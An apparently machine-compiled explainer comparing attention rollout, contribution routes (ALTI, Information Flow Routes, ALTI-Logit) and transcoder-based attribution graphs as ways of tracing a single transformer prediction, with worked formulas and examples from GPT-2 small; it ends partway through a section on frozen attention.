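# When attention rollout, contribution routes and attribution graphs disagree about one prediction

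## Three pictures of one prediction, and what counts as a conflict between them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers often study how a model reaches a single prediction by drawing a flow graph. The graph's nodes are internal states of the model, and its weighted edges measure how much one state feeds into another. A path is a chain of edges from an input token to the output. A developer can use the graph to check, for example, which sentence of a long document an answer came from.

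Attention rollout, contribution routes and attribution graphs are three families of methods for computing the edge weights. On the same model and prompt, they can rank different tokens first and draw different paths from those tokens to the output. Some of these differences are contradictions, while others arise because the methods show different aspects of the same computation. Telling which is which requires some knowledge of the transformer's parts.

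### The parts of a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of the residual stream, and all three kinds of graph rely on that description. The model turns each input token into a vector, then keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that is the standard test model in this field, has 12 layers.

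A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. The attention block has several attention heads, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each head does two jobs.

The head first determines where to copy from. At position *i*, it computes a query vector from the residual stream there, and a key vector at every position *j* up to and including *i*, since models of this kind cannot use later positions. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each *j*. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

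The second job is the copying itself. The head computes a value vector $v_j$ from the residual stream at each position *j*, scales it by the attention weight $a_{ij}$, and adds the results to the stream at *i*. Over all heads *h* of a layer, the update is

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j .$$

With the attention weights held constant, this sum is linear in the earlier states, apart from a normalisation step that rescales each vector before it enters a block. The weights are not linear in those states, because they come from a softmax over products of queries and keys. Many of the later problems come from this split between where a head copies from and what it copies.

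After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The final stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each of these, if we treat the last normalisation as a constant.

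### Ablation and patching

A flow graph describes a run of the model as it happened, while an intervention changes the run. In ablation, the experimenter removes an internal state, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over other inputs, and measures the effect on the output. In patching, the experimenter replaces the state with its value on another, chosen input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, moving an MLP output from one prompt's run into another's changes the answer from "Italy" to "France". Path patching sends the replacement only to certain later components, while the rest of the model still receives the original.

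Interventions give causal evidence, which a flow graph alone does not, but they have their own weaknesses. Zeroing a state can put the model in conditions that never occur in normal use, later components can compensate for what the experimenter removed, and the result of a patch depends on which other input supplied the replacement.

### The three kinds of flow graph

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout. The method uses attention weights as edges, mixes them with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. It does not use the value vectors.

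Contribution routes score each edge by how much its vector supplies of the sum the model computes. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduced the main method, which starts at the final state and traces backwards, keeping only edges that score above a threshold.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are sparse substitutes whose units, called features, often match a concept that a person can name. The nodes are the features active on the prompt, and the edges are their linear effects on later features and on the output. The method computes these effects with frozen attention, meaning that it treats the attention weights from this run as constants.

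### The standard test case

It is easier to judge whether two graphs conflict when the mechanism behind the prediction is already partly understood. The usual choice is indirect object identification, where a typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 small assigns a higher logit to the right name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average difference is 3.56.

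They then looked for the circuit, the subgraph of the model responsible for this behaviour, by path patching. The replacement values came from sentences of the same form with three different names, so that nobody's name occurs twice. Starting at the logits and working back, they arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are these:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads give the same signal by a detour through the word after the first "John", with help from previous-token heads.
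2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up that signal. What they write changes the queries of the heads in the next step, steering them away from "John".
3. Also at the final "to", three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The signal in the first two steps is mostly a pointer to the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the early heads' outputs to carry a different position for that "John", the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it does when the S-inhibition heads are patched. When they changed the name but kept its position, the figure was under 8%.

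The second "John" has a large effect on the answer because it changes where the name movers attend. Hardly any of that effect comes from copying "John" forward. This makes the task a hard test for any graph that follows copied content and treats the attention weights as fixed.

The circuit is a good but incomplete reference. With everything outside it ablated to averages, it keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when the same team searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full logit difference. Removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else take over the copying. Two further heads lower the right name's logit. The study also did not examine the MLPs, and it describes an average over many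 sentences, whereas a flow graph describes one.

### Differences of unit

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Most named a different set of top features (here, inputs such as a loan applicant's salary), a different order among them, or an opposite sign. Almost none cared about the raw numbers, and 24 of the 25 said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. The same caution applies to flow graphs, whose units differ in several ways.

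| | Attention rollout | Contribution routes (Information Flow Routes) | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | states of the residual stream | states of the residual stream, with heads and MLPs as edges | features, input tokens, error terms, logits |
| Scores | never negative | never negative | positive or negative |
| What the scores explain | the final state as a whole | the final state as a whole | chosen output tokens |

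*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) illustrates the last row, which is easy to overlook. The study ran several scoring methods on GPT-2 small with the three-name control sentences, measuring how much the third name contributes to predicting itself and how much it contributes to predicting one of the other names. Information Flow Routes gave 7.2% both times because its scores do not depend on the output token, so the match is not evidence about how the model handles names. AttnLRP, which passes a signed relevance score backwards through the layers, gave 54.5% for the name itself and −4.3% for the other name. It would be a mistake to treat the difference between 7.2% and 54.5% as a conflict, since only the AttnLRP score depends on which name is being predicted.

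Heads and features are different units too, but a circuit of features can sometimes be matched to a circuit of heads. Ge, Zhu and colleagues traced features through GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John prompt in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), handling the attention scores in a separate step. They report close agreement with the circuit of heads, along with small differences in mechanism depending on whether "Mary" or "John" comes first, which earlier work had not separated. The two matched less closely in a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations discuss in a 2025 post. The graph contains a feature that is active only when the input year ends in a number close to 11, and it differs somewhat from the published circuit of heads for the same task. They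 suspect that the training of sparse transcoders favours such narrow features, and that graphs for many different years might show something more general.

Methods can also appear to conflict because they use different baselines. Contribution routes show which heads contributed to a prediction, while path patching shows which heads contributed in one sentence but not in a comparison sentence. Ferrando and Voita found that their routes for the Mary-and-John task consist largely of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, plus several that path patching had not found. These extra heads are active in nearly every sentence of this form, whether or not a name is repeated, and they disappeared once Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for the three-name sentences. Path patching performs that subtraction from the start, because whatever the two sentences share cancels out.

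### Differences that remain

Suppose two graphs use the same units, with the same output token, the same baseline, and scores summed to the same nodes. They may still differ in how they rank tokens, the route they show between the same tokens, the layer in which they place the computation, or the sign of a score.

Rankings can differ even between graphs that start from identical numbers. Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass through them. In one example, the language model BERT had to fill in "his" or "her" in the sentence "Mary convinced John of ___ love". Only attention flow gave the two names weights in line with the model's choice. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, found a much wider gap in newer models. They used the attention weights of a Qwen3 and a Llama model to score 12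 words in each of 64 Wikipedia questions per model. A score based on the single strongest path to the output ranked the word containing the answer first in 55 of the 64 cases for one model and 60 for the other. Rollout and attention flow did so in at most 13. Different units can't explain this gap, because every score came from the same attention weights and ranked the same words.

Two pictures can conflict over the route even when both connect the same input token to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph of how the small model Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". One set of paths goes from "Dallas" through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin", and another goes straight from "Dallas" to the answer. A graph with only the direct paths would also show that "Dallas" matters, but it would give a different account of the computation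 because it would omit the intermediate step.

Comparing layers takes more care. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3 models short lookup problems and found that the strongest path usually crosses from the answer's position to the final position at one layer, the 20th of 28 in the two smaller models. If a contribution-based graph of the same run showed the crossing at layer 10, this would be a real conflict about when the model reads the answer. An attribution graph is harder to compare with either result because features in one common type of transcoder read at one layer and write to all later ones, so a feature's place in the graph does not determine the layer at which it acts.

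The data of Chen and colleagues include a clear example of a conflict in sign. In the control sentences, AttnLRP gave the third name −4.3% of the credit for predicting another name in the sentence, as above, while UNPACK, their own contribution-based method, gave it +8.7%. Both methods use signed scores and had the same target, so they disagree about whether the name slightly hindered or slightly helped the prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that no ground truth exists for this comparison, so we can't tell from the scores alone which method is right.

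Some cases are hard to classify as conflicts. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly completed with "DAG". In the attribution graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. They guess that "National" acts mainly by changing attention weights, an influence the graph leaves out because attention is frozen. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that freezing attention makes the direct effects exact but ignores what features do to the attention pattern. If an ablation showed that "National" matters a lot, it is not obvious whether the graph would be wrong about the word or would just omit one of the ways a word can matter.

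Researchers interpret such conflicts in three main ways. Some think at least one of the graphs is wrong about what the model computes. Others think the graphs measure different things, so all of them can be correct. The most sceptical view is that the computation has no single true path, and several incompatible graphs can describe it equally well.

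## How attention rollout and contribution routes score a path

Attention rollout and contribution routes produce graphs of much the same shape. Both graphs have nodes for the residual stream at each token position and layer, and both connect a position to itself and to earlier positions one layer below. The methods differ in how they weight each edge and how they combine the weights along a path.

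### Attention rollout

Rollout needs only the attention weights from a single run. Abnar and Zuidema first average the weights over all heads in each layer $\ell$ to get a matrix $W_\ell$. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of position *i*'s attention that goes to position *j*, so every row sums to 1.

These matrices leave out the residual stream, through which each position keeps what it already had. Abnar and Zuidema write the states of a layer as $V_\ell$ and assume that attention copies them in proportion to the weights. The states of the next layer are then

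$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + W_\ell V_\ell = (W_\ell + I)\,V_\ell ,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Dividing by 2 makes the rows sum to 1 again, so the edge weights are the entries of

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I .$$

The last step multiplies these matrices across all *L* layers, giving $A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$. Each entry of the product is a sum over paths. With two layers and three tokens, for example, the score of token 1 for position 3 is

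$$A_2(3,1)\,A_1(1,1) \;+\; A_2(3,2)\,A_1(2,1) \;+\; A_2(3,3)\,A_1(3,1) .$$

In the first term, the information stays at position 1 in layer 1 and moves to position 3 in layer 2. In the second, it goes through position 2, and in the third, it moves to position 3 in layer 1 and stays there. A path's score is the product of its edge weights, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of all its paths. The scores of all input tokens for the final position add up to 1, so one token's score can rise only if the combined score of the others falls.

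Because averaging hides the individual heads, Abnar and Zuidema study a single head by multiplying its attention matrix by the rollout of the averaged layers below. They warn that following heads separately through several layers would wrongly assume that the model never mixes their outputs.

### Attention flow

Attention flow starts from the same matrices $A_\ell$ but treats the entries as edge capacities, so a path can carry no more than its smallest capacity. If a path has edges of 0.5 and 0.4, rollout gives it 0.2 and attention flow gives it 0.4. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the largest total that can pass from the token to the output without exceeding any edge's capacity. Adding up the path capacities would not work because paths often share edges, which would be counted more than once. The total is an upper limit on how much could have passed, unlike rollout's score, which estimates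 the actual amount.

Attention flow is slow because its algorithm has to run once for every input token. On Wikipedia questions, Jin and colleagues needed about 73 seconds per prompt for attention flow and 0.1 milliseconds for rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer, which they trained to predict whether the missing verb of a sentence is singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Then they compared these changes with the attention-based scores, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The averages over 2,000 sentences were as follows:

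| Scores taken at | Raw attention weights | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Layer 6 (last) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow both do far better than the raw attention weights, which describe states that already mix many tokens. But the first layer's raw weights do almost as well as rollout over all six layers, so the extra computation adds little on this task. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods against gradients instead of blanked tokens, the last-layer figures were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

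The results on a pretrained model were much weaker. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that others had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients over 100 sentences were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The standard deviation between sentences was about 0.2, so we can't learn much about that model from either method. The pronoun evidence consists of two sentences. Only attention flow matched BERT's choice in "Mary convinced John of ___ love", but both methods did in "The author talked to Sara about ___ book". Abnar and Zuidema consider attention flow more reliable than rollout. They suspect that rollout's strict proportions don't help when the whole approach rests on so many simplifications.

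### Why early tokens score high

All of these tests used models in which each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in GPT-style models, where a token cannot attend to later ones, both methods would favour the first tokens unless the user corrects for it.

Jin and colleagues explain the bias by counting paths. A path from position *s* to the final position *t* can move forward or stay put at each of the *L* layers, which gives

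$$\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

possible paths. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 paths from the token just before the final one and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. If every edge had the same weight, a token's rollout score would grow roughly with the distance to the power $L-1$, and its attention flow would grow in proportion to the distance.

The bias persists even though real edges differ in strength. In Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Flow from a token at position *s* can reach the final position only through last-layer edges that start at *s* or later, so the combined capacity of those edges limits the flow. Earlier tokens rank higher because they can use more of these edges. In one of the models, the flow always equaled this limit, so the content of the tokens played no part in their order.

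Which tokens rollout favours depends on how many layers it covers. When Jin and colleagues applied it to the first two layers of the smaller Qwen3 models, it favoured recent tokens, with a correlation of 0.59 between a token's score and its closeness to the answer. Over all 28 layers, it favoured earlier tokens, with a correlation of −0.66. They tested the standard versions of both methods, without the correction that Abnar and Zuidema advised.

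*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that the rollouts of different texts look alike, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. It attributes this to attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive much attention but pass on little. Rollout doesn't capture how little they pass on, because it uses the attention weight and ignores the vector that the weight multiplies.

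### Scoring the vectors that attention adds

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring that vector as well. Their norm-based analysis scores position *j* by the length of the vector a head copies from it to position *i*, $\lVert a_{ij} v_j \rVert$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the value vector, converted to the width of the residual stream. A position with a large attention weight therefore gets a low score if its value vector is close to zero.

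Earlier work had found that many heads in BERT give very large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, although changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that the separator's value vectors are short where its attention weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words, weight and length are almost unrelated (−0.06). The heads seem to attend to the separator when there is nothing to copy. BERT also appears to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter value vectors. Rarer words have longer value vectors (a correlation of 0.75) but don't get larger attention weights (0.06).

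The same idea makes it possible to check rollout's assumption about the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of a whole attention block, including the residual stream and the normalisation step, into a part that came from other positions and a part that the position kept from itself. They define the mixing ratio as the length of the first part divided by the sum of the two lengths. The estimate for BERT falls as the analysis takes in more of the block:

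| What the estimate uses | Average mixing ratio in BERT |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights mixed half and half with the identity, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Attention weights, value vectors and the residual stream | 22.3% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% |

The final figure for the related model RoBERTa is 16.2%. Rollout therefore overstates how much these models mix tokens in each layer by a factor of two to three. A smaller constant would not fix this, because the ratio in BERT ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% depending on the token and layer.

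Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested the one-half rule in ten pretrained GPT-style models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They computed three rollouts that differed only in how they weighted attention against the residual stream: without the residual stream, with the fixed half, and with a separate weight for each layer, measured from the lengths of the vectors involved. They compared each rollout with the average influence of every position on the prediction, estimated from gradients. On a scale where 0 means identical profiles and 1 means all the influence sits at the wrong end of the text, the average distance was 0.62 without the residual stream, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured weights.

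Giving the residual stream a fixed half share is therefore hardly better than leaving it out. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove that, for models whose weights stay within certain bounds, any constant share for attention moves all of rollout's weight to the first token as the number of layers grows. Their comparison averages over many texts, and for some of the models they removed the tokens' content from the attention weights. It shows that rollout gets the influence of positions wrong, but it doesn't measure how well a corrected rollout would pick out the important word in a single prompt.

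DINOv2-L, an image model that treats patches of a picture as tokens, is a more extreme example. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports that the rows of the model's rollout matrix are almost identical after 24 layers. If attention alone mixed the patches in the way rollout assumes, they would all end up with nearly the same representation. Yet the model's patch features support tasks such as estimating depth from one image, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. Something that rollout omits must keep them distinct. The candidates are the value vectors, the MLPs, the normalisation and the true weight of the residual stream.

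### ALTI and the proximity rule

A vector's length says nothing about its direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite ways cancel out. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore score each vector by how close it comes to the sum. Their method is called ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. Suppose that a state *y* is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$. Then

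$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right),$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)} .$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues prefer it to Euclidean length because a few vector entries in these models are extremely large and would dominate the result if squared.

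The formula compares each entry of $z_j$ with the matching entry of *y*. If the two have the same sign and the entry of $z_j$ is no larger in absolute value, it adds its absolute value to the proximity. If the signs differ, it subtracts its absolute value. If the signs match but the entry of $z_j$ is larger, it adds the absolute value of *y*'s entry minus the excess.

For example, $y = (4, 2)$ is the sum of $(5, 1)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Its norm $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is 6, and the distances of the three vectors from $y$ are 2, 8 and 4. The proximities are therefore 4, 0 and 2, and the importances are 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Norm-based analysis would rank the second vector above the third because its Euclidean length is greater. The proximity rule assigns it zero importance because it points away from the sum, although removing it would change the sum to $(6, 2)$. The rule measures how much a vector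 resembles the result, which can differ from how much the result would change without the vector.

ALTI applies the rule to each layer's attention block and includes the residual stream as one of the summands. This gives a matrix of importances for each layer. As in rollout, each row sums to 1, and ALTI multiplies the matrices across layers. A path's score is still the product of its edges, but each edge now reflects the value vectors and the actual strength of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI beat gradient-based methods and earlier methods of the same kind in tests that delete the top-ranked words.

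### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita reused the proximity rule but dropped the multiplication. Their graph has two nodes per position in each layer, one for the residual stream after the attention block and one for the stream after the MLP. The stream after the attention block is the sum of the previous residual stream and one vector for each combination of head and source position. The stream after the MLP is the sum of the MLP's output and the stream that entered the MLP. The proximity rule assigns each vector a share of the sum it belongs to.

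A search from the top down then selects the routes:

1. Start at the final position's state after the last layer.
2. Compute the importance of every edge that leads into this state.
3. Keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, together with the states they come from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of those states until the search reaches the input tokens.

Ferrando and Voita discard the single-head edges below the threshold, rescale the rest, and then add up the edges from different heads that connect the same two states. This takes one run of the model, so it is about a hundred times faster than a search by patching.

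The threshold applies to each edge separately, so a route survives if every edge on it matters enough to the next state, even if the route as a whole contributes very little. Ferrando and Voita use τ = 0.04 to draw the graph for the Mary-and-John prompt. At that setting, a path of four edges with an importance of 0.05 each would stay in the graph, although their product is only about six millionths. Thirty edges of 0.03 into the same state would all disappear, even though together they make up 90% of it. Rollout and ALTI would give the single path almost no weight and count the thirty weak edges in full. Contribution routes therefore suit computations in which a few heads account for most of the result, and they can miss influence spread across many heads.

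The scores also depend on how finely one divides the sum. Ferrando and Voita note that MLPs usually get higher importance than heads. They expected this because a head is only a small part of the attention block, while the MLP is not divided.

When Ferrando and Voita applied contribution routes to Llama 2 7B, they found that all heads and MLPs contribute close to nothing at the first full stop of a text, except in the first and last few layers. The graph for that token is nearly a straight line up the residual stream, even with τ at 0.01. For most of the model's depth, the token serves as an attention sink for later tokens, like the marker at the beginning of the text. Rollout would still assign half of the edge weight there to attention at every layer, because its formula fixes that share.

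### ALTI-Logit

None of the scores so far depends on which token the model predicts. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, whose score is specific to one output token *w*. The method relies on a logit being a sum over everything the model adds to the final position's residual stream.

The method first takes the vector that attention in layer $\ell$ copies from position *j* to the final position, and multiplies it by the output matrix's column for *w*. The result, $\Delta_{\ell,j}$, is how much this vector raises or lowers the logit of *w*. Unlike a proximity score, it can be negative.

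By the time attention copies the state at position *j*, however, it already contains information from other tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore divides $\Delta_{\ell,j}$ among the input tokens according to their ALTI shares in that state. If $m_{j,s}$ is the share of input token *s*, the token's total is

$$\sum_\ell \sum_j m^{\ell-1}_{j,s}\, \Delta_{\ell,j} .$$

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction "time". Two states add 10 and 4 to its logit. The earlier word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so "upon" receives $10 \cdot \tfrac12 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 6$. This calculation assumes that each part of a state affects the logit in proportion to its share, but a quarter of a state could supply all of the increase.

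A contrastive version of the method explains the difference between two logits. After the text "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small's logit for "has" is 3.1 higher than its logit for "have", and the method attributes this difference mainly to "report", the head noun of the subject.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on sentences in which grammar determines the relevant word. They compared it with a simpler version that credits each state's update to the token at its own position, without ALTI shares. They scored each method by how high it ranked the relevant word, with 1 meaning that the word always came first. For verbs whose subject lies 8 to 16 tokens back on average, ALTI-Logit scored between 0.57 and 0.64 in GPT-2 small and the simpler version between 0.45 and 0.57. When the relevant word came immediately before the prediction, as in "these children", the simpler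 version did better (0.74 against 0.65). Tracing the mixture of tokens in each state seems to help over long distances but add noise over short ones.

On indirect object identification, both versions scored a perfect 1.0, while deleting each word in turn and measuring the change scored 0.87. But this test treats only the name the model should copy as relevant. On the Mary-and-John prompt, a method gets a perfect score for ranking "Mary" first, wherever it ranks the second "John". Since the second "John" also has a large effect on the answer, a method that ranked it first might describe the model correctly and still score lower.

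Ferrando and colleagues also compared several edge scores on a German–English translation model, using sentences in which human annotators had marked which words correspond. The error rate against these alignments fell with each added ingredient, from 48.6% for attention weights to 41.4% for vector lengths, 38.8% for a distance rule like ALTI's and 26.0% for logit updates. This is encouraging, although a model doesn't necessarily translate using the correspondences that people would mark.

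### What each method leaves out

| | Value vectors | Residual stream | MLPs | Output token | What set the attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout, attention flow | left out | fixed at one half | left out | left out | left out |
| ALTI | included | measured | left out | left out | left out |
| Information Flow Routes | included | measured | one edge each | left out | left out |
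| ALTI-Logit | included | measured | scored separately | included | left out |

One reason for leaving out the MLPs is that they move nothing between positions, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* points out. But an MLP can change what a position contains, and so what later heads copy from it. Information Flow Routes shows how much each MLP adds, but the MLP edge and the residual edge beside it lead down to the same state. The graph doesn't show which part of that state the MLP used, so the search continues from the whole state. ALTI-Logit gives each MLP's direct effect on the logit as a separate term and doesn't pass it on to the input tokens. Ferrando and colleagues found that some of these effects are quite specific. For example, one MLP unit favours singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that". ALTI-Logit's token scores omit this effect, although it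 depends on an input word.

The last column of the table is the same for every method. All of them take the attention weights from the run as given, and Ferrando and Voita say that they treat the weights as constants for each prediction. No edge represents a query or a key. In the Mary-and-John prompt, contribution routes can include what the S-inhibition heads add to the stream at the final "to", but they have no edge for the main effect of that addition, which is to change the name movers' queries. Rollout gives the second "John" some weight because heads attend to it, but it treats that weight as content passed to the output. In both graphs, "Mary" gets the credit for a copying step that depends on the second "John".

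## How attribution graphs trace features

In attention rollout and contribution routes, the whole residual stream at a given token and layer is one node. If a path goes through the node for "Dallas" in layer 10, the graph doesn't show whether the path carries the city's name, its state, or something else. Attribution graphs split the residual stream into features, so different pieces of information have their own nodes.

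### Why the nodes are features

Heads and whole MLPs are too coarse for this purpose because, as Ameisen and colleagues note, each plays many unrelated roles in different texts. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP, but many neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

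Researchers train a second, much wider network to express the model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions. An earlier tool of this kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs a vector from itself, so it shows what the vector contains but not how an MLP turned its input into its output. As Ge and colleagues explain, the MLP's activation function lies between the features before and after it, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

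A per-layer transcoder computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $h$ is the MLP's input, $z$ lists the activations of the features, and $\hat m$ is the predicted output. The function $f$ sets most activations to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output when it is active. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and penalises both the prediction error and the amount of activity in $z$. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features per layer.

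Features in a cross-layer transcoder read from one layer but have a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell'$ is then a sum over all layers up to that point:

$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell .$$

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its error was about 21.7%. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

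### A substitute that reproduces the prediction

Putting the transcoders in place of the MLPs gives a substitute model, which Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. It runs on any prompt, but its predictions often differ from the original model's, because each layer's error changes the input to the next. They therefore build a corrected version for every prompt they study:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
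2. They compute which transcoder features are active on this run.
3. At each position and layer, they add an error term, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.
4. They hold the recorded attention weights and normalisation factors constant.

The corrected substitute has exactly the same internal states and logits as the original model on this prompt. This match does not measure the quality of the transcoders, because it would be just as exact if they predicted zero everywhere and the error terms supplied the whole MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

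Each error term becomes a node in the graph with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the substitute explains where the error comes from.

### How to compute an edge

The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. For per-layer transcoders, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, this weight is a product of three parts:

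$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top}\, J\, e_t .$$

Here $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and the matrix $J$ describes how the model carries a vector from the source's location to the target's. With a cross-layer transcoder, one adds up these products over all the layers the source writes to before the target reads.

The matrix $J$ is a sum over paths through the residual stream and the attention heads. No path goes through an MLP, because the features and error terms replace the MLPs. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and by the fixed matrix that the head uses for copying. A single edge can therefore combine many paths through different heads, which contribution routes would show separately.

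The input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The residual stream that the feature reads is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs and error terms. Since attention and normalisation are constant, each of these vectors arrives independently of the others. The feature's input, $h_t$, is the dot product of the stream with the encoder vector, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Apart from constant bias terms, this gives

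$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t} .$$

The sum equals the feature's input before the function $f$ determines whether the feature is active. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in a diffusion model for images, decomposes this input because the decomposition is exact. It can also explain why a feature stayed inactive.

An edge is an exact share of a feature's input, but it doesn't always predict how much the feature's activation would change if its source were removed. Suppose a feature receives edges of +5, +3 and −2, for a total input of 6, and its activation equals its input above 2 and is zero otherwise. Removing the first source would lower the input to 1 and switch the feature off, so its activation would fall by 6 rather than 5.

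### Frozen attention as a design choice

Without frozen attention, the sum would not be exact. A feature could change the attention weights that multiply other features' contributions, so the total could not be split into a separate share for each source. Because attention is frozen, the attribution graph shows what the heads move given where they attend, but not why they attend there.

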